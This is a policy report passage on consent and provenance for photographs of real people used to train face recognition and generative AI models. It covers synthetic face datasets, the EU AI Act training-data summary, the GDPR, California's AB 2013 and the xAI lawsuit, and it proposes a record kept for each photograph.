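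Synthetic faces may be closer to replacing real ones in testing. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo (2026) compared 12 synthetic datasets with seven real test sets, using 24 trained models. Results on MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with those on the real tests about as well as the real tests agreed with one another. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need real photographs for the test itself.

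### The real photographs behind synthetic faces

The generators used to make synthetic face datasets were trained on photographs of real people, mostly from CASIA-WebFace, WebFace4M or FFHQ. The first two consist of pictures, mainly of celebrities, scraped without the consent of the people in them. FFHQ has 70,000 pictures from Flickr under open licences.

The other models used to make synthetic faces also have training data. Vec2Face relies on a recognition model trained on Glint360K, which is derived from MS-Celeb-1M. Arc2Face fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on an enlarged version of WebFace42M. A developer who downloads either synthetic set gets no real person's photograph but still benefits from millions of real people's faces.

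Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider FFHQ a significant step towards consent because the photographers chose licences that allow reuse. As with MegaFace, a photographer's licence does not show that the people in the pictures agreed. FFHQ lets people opt out, but Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow because many people do not know they are in the dataset. Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer make the same mistake about licences in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023). They describe openly licensed pictures of 640 celebrities as "legally and ethically compliant" and attribute the licences to the celebrities' own choices, although photographers normally grant them.

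### Do real faces leak through?

A generator may copy a face from its training data. To check, Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched CASIA-WebFace for the real pictures closest to those in each synthetic set. The closest matches most often had a similarity below 0.4, which suggests that most of the invented people are distinct from the real ones. But Vec2Face, SFace2 and GANDiffFace also had some much closer matches. When the researchers looked at the most similar pairs, copying seemed clearest in IDNet and IDiff-Face.

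Leakage is plausible in IDNet because its generator learns one category for each real person in the training data, so it cannot produce more people than it learned from. The Vec2Face paper reports that 0.4% of the generated samples overlapped with real people and were removed, but another team argues that the method fails to create new identities. An earlier study of HyperFace could not determine whether real faces had leaked, but found the strongest resemblance to real faces in pictures of children. That is worrying for families, although recognition models may also be worse at telling children apart.

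A high similarity score can occur without leakage. DigiFace-1M, which uses no photographs from CASIA-WebFace, also had a few close matches. Its highest scores involved malformed faces. One real picture of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven datasets, which suggests that the recognition model was making mistakes. Researchers have also paid little attention to whether someone could deliberately reconstruct training photographs from synthetic ones, so a dataset with no obvious matches may still be unsafe.

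### Generators without scraped photographs

At least one large synthetic dataset, Microsoft's DigiFace-1M, avoids scraped faces. Microsoft built it from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented, three years after withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M. The company combined the scans with artificial hair, clothes and accessories to produce 1.22 million pictures of 110,000 invented people. The faces look unnatural, and even a model trained on the full set reaches only 85.3% accuracy on the five tests.

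Another team used Arc2Face to make these faces more realistic, and raised accuracy to 88.1% with a third as many pictures. Because Arc2Face depends on WebFace42M, the new pictures do too. Anyone who checks only the original scans would think that everyone whose data went into the new pictures had consented.

Collecting consented photographs to train a generator would cost far less than collecting them to train a recognition model. At the $10.75 per picture that Sony paid, a set the size of FFHQ (70,000 pictures) would cost about $750,000. One competition allowed generators trained on FFHQ but not on CASIA-WebFace. A recognition model trained on IDiff-Face, the best dataset that met the competition's rules at the time, scores 88.2% on the five tests. A generator trained on a similar number of consented pictures might do about as well. FHIBE's pictures could not be included, because its terms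 prohibit this kind of training. The developer would also need a recognition model to measure the synthetic faces, and would have to train it on consented pictures too.

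## Provenance standards for the training data of frontier models

A developer that pays people for photographs used with consent still needs a way to show that it used only those. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, learn from images as well as text. Their developers can use scraped family blogs, public datasets, licensed archives and their own users' uploads. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish some information about these sources, but neither law requires them to say whether the people in a photograph agreed to its use.

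### The EU's public summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, including free open-source models, to publish a summary of the models' training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The summary must cover every stage of training, but how much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from.

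| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether they were text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer scraped | Its crawlers and how they behave, the dates, the kinds of site, and the domains that supplied the most content |
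| Users of the developer's own services | Whether it used their data, from which services, and of what type |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The developer must also give the amount of each type of data, but only within broad ranges. The top range for images is over a billion, so a developer with LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pictures would tick the same box as one with a hundred times as many.

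A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of one type, such as images, that the developer used. A developer whose public image datasets totaled 12.8 billion pictures, the size of CommonPool, would have to name only those with more than 384 million. Yahoo's Flickr collection has 99 million photographs and MegaFace has 3.3 million, so the developer could train on both without naming either.

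For scraped pages, the developer lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A family's own small website would probably not make the list. A blog hosted on a large platform would appear only under the platform's name, because the list gives only main domains such as "example.com". Developers that use a ready-made collection, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, do not have to list the domains inside it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell people on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

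The Commission says the summary may help people exercise their data protection rights, but its template was clearly designed with copyright in mind. Developers must describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but no required field concerns the people shown, their ages or their permission. The Commission justifies requiring little disclosure about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licence and already know about it. That is reasonable for a photographer who signed a licence, but the people in the photographs, such as a bridesmaid at a wedding, are not parties to it.

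The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can check whether a summary is properly filled in but does not check whether a particular picture was in the training data.

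For models released before August 2025, the Commission's notice gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they may leave gaps and explain them. This concession is practical, but it also excuses developers that never recorded where their pictures came from.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it did not change the wording of the duty to publish a summary of training data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which concerns the summary.

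### When a developer trained on personal data unlawfully

The summary tells outsiders roughly what a developer used, but the GDPR determines whether the developer was allowed to use it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the request of the Irish regulator. One of its questions was what happens to a model if the developer processed personal data unlawfully to train it. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* summarizes the three situations it covers:

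- **The same company trains and uses the model, which still contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful.
- **Another company uses the model.** That company should have checked where the training data came from, and regulators may penalize it if it did not.
- **The developer anonymizes the model before anyone uses it.** The GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, so the original breach should not affect its use. Any new personal data that people process with the model are still covered.

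A model is anonymous in this sense only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could get personal data out of it, by attacking it or simply asking it questions. Slides from the EDPB (2025) note that "the bar is high".

If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, regulators could fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or make it erase part or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The opinion also mentions erasing the model, which would be the closest European equivalent of the FTC's order on the Ever app. The people in the photographs can also demand that the developer erase the unlawfully processed data.

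For face recognition, the anonymity test could perversely favor developers that scrape more faces. Öztürk and Marcel could tell almost perfectly who was in the training data of models trained on 1,000 people, but did much worse with models trained on 100,000. If regulators relied on tests like theirs, a developer with a larger dataset would find it easier to argue that its model was anonymous. The argument would be weaker for an image generator that sometimes reproduces its training pictures.

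The opinion also leaves out special categories of data, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Those categories include biometric data used to identify people, so the opinion does not settle how the GDPR's strictest rules apply to a network trained to tell faces apart.

For other personal data, developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests, the legal ground that the CNIL rejected in Clearview's case. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* reports that measures such as limiting what is scraped and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start count in a developer's favour. An early opt-out is better than one offered after training because the developer can still leave the pictures out.

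In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position that would add a new Article 88bis to the GDPR. The article would expressly allow companies to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on this ground, though its use has been legally disputed. According to White, the governments also want to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

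The privacy group noyb calls the proposal "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argues that the companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for people who were never their customers and for pictures uploaded decades ago. This may overstate the change, because the new article refers to the existing legal ground, which requires weighing both sides' interests. But noyb is right that the safeguards in the proposal, including a right to object, are already in the GDPR. If the proposal passes, a family whose blog a developer scraped will probably find it harder to argue that the developer had no legal basis.

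### California's AB 2013

Under California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems must post a summary of their training data before they release a system to Californians. The law also covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected them, and whether they include personal information.

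The law's entry on personal information uses the definition in the state's privacy statute, which leaves out much of what people have lawfully made public. A developer may therefore be able to report that a dataset full of public family blogs contains no personal information. Even if the developer reported that it did, parents would not learn whether their own pictures were included, and developers do not have to provide a searchable list.

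AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies. It also has no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. California replies that the required summaries are factual statements about a product and can be general, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

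In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

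In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute supports California, arguing that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. Lawfare notes that the ruling may also affect other AI transparency laws. I find xAI's argument about secrets weak when applied to summaries as general as the ones companies now publish, but it would be much stronger against a law that made them publish an entry for every picture.

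### What developers say about personal photographs

OpenAI's California summary covers its systems together. According to Popular AI, the summary groups the data into public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A parent can't tell from "public material" whether OpenAI used a family blog. xAI's summary is similarly broad.

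In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model and its risks, OpenAI reported that it had let people opt images out of training and had used digital fingerprints of those images to find and remove every copy from the training data. This shows that a developer can remove a known picture before training without identifying anyone in it.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and synthetic data as sources of training data. These categories describe the data's origin rather than its content, so a personal photograph could belong to several of them.

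When Google announced its Ask Photos feature in May 2024, it said it did not train generative AI products outside Google Photos on people's personal data in Google Photos. That rules out the most obvious route from a private album to a frontier model, but it does not cover training for Google Photos itself or training on pictures from public websites.

At an Australian Senate hearing in September 2024, Meta's privacy director confirmed that the company had used adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 to train AI. She said Meta did not use children's accounts, but acknowledged that it would use a photograph of a child on a parent's public account. Meta's age limit therefore depends on the age of the uploader, not the person shown.

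### Datasheets, standards, credentials and opt-outs

Developers and photographers can record more than the law requires. The main voluntary tools describe different things:

| Tool | What it describes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A whole dataset | Why and how the makers built it, what is in it, whether people were told and agreed, permitted uses, and who maintains it |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A whole dataset | Issuer, origin, dates, places, method of collection, licence, intended use, and where to find consent documents |
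| C2PA content credentials | One file | Who or what signed it, how someone made it and what edits followed |
| Machine-readable opt-out | A website, page or file | Whether the owner refuses crawling or AI training |

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset answer standard questions, including whether the people in it consented and can withdraw their consent. Sony's datasheet for FHIBE shows how useful honest, detailed answers can be. But the format does not forbid anything, so a datasheet can be complete even if the makers answer no to every question about consent.

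The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its standards for organizations that buy or exchange data. The standards use short, fixed fields that software can check, so a buyer could automatically reject any dataset without a link to consent documents. This would have been a sensible check for anyone buying photographs from an archive. But each record describes a whole dataset, so one link could cover millions of pictures with very different permissions.

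C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, developed content credentials, which are attached to individual files. A camera or editing program records how the picture was made, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes), and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the record is intact and belongs to that picture. A related specification lets the record state whether AI training is allowed, not allowed or subject to conditions.

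A valid signature does not prove that the statements are true, or that the people shown agreed to anything. The system is also of little use for old albums, since C2PA published its first specification in 2022. A website that strips metadata on upload removes the credentials too.

The best-known opt-out is robots.txt. Some developers have added their own labels to it, such as Google-Extended, which a site can use to refuse training for Gemini models while staying in Google's search results. These refusals come from websites rather than the people in the photographs, and the CommonPool audit showed that developers can easily miss them.

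### A record for one photograph

The record below combines the parts of these tools that matter for a personal photograph. No regulator or standards body has proposed it. The record and the comparison that follows are this report's own analysis. The example is a wedding picture of the bride and a seven-year-old bridesmaid, which an aunt took and a cousin uploaded.

| Field | Entry for the wedding picture |
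|---|---|
| Source and date | Page address on a photo-sharing site, uploaded June 2009, copied March 2026, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Uploader | Account number, which belongs to someone other than the photographer |
| People shown | One adult and one child, neither identified |
| Permission and its purpose | None from the bride, none from the child's parents |
| Licence | Creative Commons, chosen by the uploader; the photographer's agreement is unknown |
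| Lineage | Dataset A, version 3 |
| Removal route | Contact address, date of any request, and what the developer did |

Recording the licence and the permission separately prevents a developer from substituting one for the other. The record must also specify what the permission is for. If a bride had agreed to let a photo site sort her album by face, the entry would list that purpose, and her permission would not cover an image generator.

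A record doesn't stop a developer from using a picture, so there must also be a rule for what a developer may use. A strict rule would exclude the wedding picture, because it would allow a picture into training only if every recognizable person in it, or a parent for a child, had agreed to that use, or if the developer had removed the people from it.

The lineage field in a photograph's record needs to list only the dataset the photograph entered, not every later use. Each dataset's record lists the datasets it came from, and each model's record lists its training datasets and any older models that it was distilled from or that labelled its data. If someone makes dataset B from dataset A, trains model M on B and distils M into a smaller model N, a program can follow these links from the photograph to A, B, M and N. If the makers of derived datasets had kept such links, a researcher who downloaded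 MS1MV3 would have seen that it came from a withdrawn dataset. The links stop wherever someone copies the data without keeping a record, which is likely to happen often.

Developers should not publish these records in full, because a public list of which accounts contain pictures of children would itself be dangerous. Instead, they could let people submit a photograph, then compute its fingerprint and tell them whether it was used. A fingerprint designed to survive resizing would also match smaller copies. Regulators and auditors could inspect the full records in confidence.

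### The record and the rules tested on five cases

Read literally, the AI Act's summary and AB 2013 would miss most of the earlier cases. The summary covers general-purpose models and AB 2013 covers generative ones, whereas Everalbum, Clarifai and many users of the Flickr datasets worked on face recognition. The table therefore uses a more generous test and shows whether each rule would have prevented, exposed or missed the failure if it had applied at the time to the model concerned. The last column is based on the strict rule above.

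| Case and failure | AI Act summary | Opinion 28/2024 | AB 2013 | Record with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr: researchers treated copyright licences as enough | Partly exposed: dataset named if large, but not the lack of consent | Missed: no duty to publish | Partly exposed: source and licensing | Prevented: no permission from people shown |
| Ever: the company trained on customers' albums | Exposed: it must name the service | Possibly exposed: business customers should ask about the data | Exposed: source and personal information | Prevented: agreement to sort albums did not cover security products |
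| OkCupid: executives gave photographs to Clarifai | Missed: a general description is enough for a secret private dataset | Possibly exposed: Clarifai's customers should ask | Possibly exposed: source or owner, if named | Prevented if Clarifai followed the rule, otherwise exposed only by an audit |
| Photobucket: the company took silence as consent | Missed: a buyer need only say that it licensed images | Missed: no known model to investigate | Partly exposed: licensing, but not how users "agreed" | Prevented: silence is not permission |
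| CommonPool: makers scraped family photographs | Exposed: name and link | Mostly missed: developers could claim legitimate interests | Partly exposed: broad description | Mostly prevented: software would still miss some faces |

The existing rules work best when a developer uses a public dataset or its own customers' pictures, and worst when a company obtains photographs privately from another company, which is also the hardest case for outsiders to discover. In the OkCupid case, AB 2013 looks somewhat better than the EU summary because it requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets. In practice, a developer could hide the transfer just as well under AB 2013 with a phrase like "data from partnerships".

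The record's good results are partly built in, because a rule that requires consent will exclude pictures without it. Whether companies would obey is harder to judge. Everalbum asked for permission in the places where it faced biometric laws, so a clear legal duty would probably have changed its behaviour. OkCupid told the FTC that it had not shared users' information, and a company willing to do that could also write false records. But Clarifai would have needed to forge permissions for nearly three million photographs, and an investigator could have tested them by contacting a few dozen users.

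### Asking everyone in billions of pictures

Opponents of requiring each person's consent can argue that the datasets are too large. CommonPool alone has some three billion pictures with detected faces. Buying that many at the $10.75 Sony paid for each FHIBE picture would cost more than $32 billion, and nobody could find most of the people in the existing pictures. Requiring consent could also make the data less representative, since people who are hard to reach or have little time would be missing. A model trained mainly on willing adults from a few countries might work worse for everyone else.

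This is a convincing argument against seeking permission for every existing picture, but it doesn't show that developers need all those pictures. CommonPool would still have more than nine billion without them, and blurring faces made little difference to its makers' test results. To train a model to depict people, a developer could add a smaller set of pictures obtained with consent. A million pictures at Sony's price would cost about $11 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. It is unclear whether a million would be enough to train a good image generator.

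Developers can also license photographs from stock agencies, which generally require a signed release from recognizable people in pictures sold for advertising. An old release may not mention AI training, so the developer would have to check its terms or ask for consent again, but the agency at least has a record of who signed it.

### Should public photographs stay usable?

Search engines, historians and journalists use public pictures without asking everyone in them, and society benefits. Models that describe photographs to blind people need to learn what ordinary families, homes and celebrations look like. If developers could train only on pictures they had consent to use, companies with billions of users to ask would gain an advantage over universities and non-profits. Those companies' datasets would be private, so outsiders could not audit them as they audited CommonPool.

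General image training also often does little harm to any one person. The generators in the NAMESAKES study could not reliably draw the least famous people from their names, and one birthday picture among billions probably makes little difference to a model.

I find this argument fairly strong for general models and weak for face recognition, where the developer uses people's faces to build a tool for telling people apart. For general models, it may be reasonable to let developers use public pictures of adults if they remove names and locations, honour opt-outs and offer a way to look up a picture before training. I would still exclude recognizable children, because they did not publish the pictures and their parents often didn't either. Neither this looser rule nor the stricter one would stop anyone from viewing, linking to or reporting on a public photograph.

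### Small developers and trade secrets

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a different California bill, A.B. 412, which would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on (Mullin, 2025, *California's A.B. 412*). Mullin calls this an impossible standard that could crush start-ups and strengthen the largest companies. In a later article, on Techdirt's *ab 412* page, Mullin explains that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against and that copyright information online is often missing or impossible to verify. Permission from the people shown in photographs is usually even harder to verify, because no office registers it.

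Storing the records would be cheap. At one kilobyte each, records for all of CommonPool would take 12.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Finding missing information later would cost far more, so the duty to keep records should fall mainly on whoever first collects the pictures. Dataset makers know the source and date when they copy a file, and a start-up that later uses the dataset could inherit their records. If the original makers recorded nothing, the start-up would have to filter out pictures of people or use another dataset. Either option would add a real cost, but running a face detector would cost much less than tracing three billion families.

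Trade secrecy is a stronger argument against public provenance records than against confidential ones. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what to collect. Letting people search by image fingerprint reveals less, because the searcher must already have the picture. A competitor could still submit millions of pictures to learn what the training data contains, so a developer would need to limit searches or ask for evidence that the searcher is connected to the photograph.

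### Does a record require face recognition?

Asking everyone pictured in a photo archive for permission would probably require face recognition to identify them, as it would have for Photobucket. A privacy rule that led every AI company to build a face database like Clearview's would do more harm than the training it was meant to control.

The record avoids this by counting people without identifying them. A face detector can find a face without comparing it with anyone else's, and the developer can then exclude the picture. Only people who choose to take part need to give their names or contact details. An uploader can invite them, as FHIBE's participants did with the friends and relatives who posed beside them.

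The CommonPool audit showed that detection is imperfect. A fingerprint lookup would also miss a stranger's picture of a child, because it would find only copies of photographs the parent already has. A face search could find more pictures of the child, but the developer would first have to build an index of children's faces. I would accept missing some pictures to avoid creating that index.
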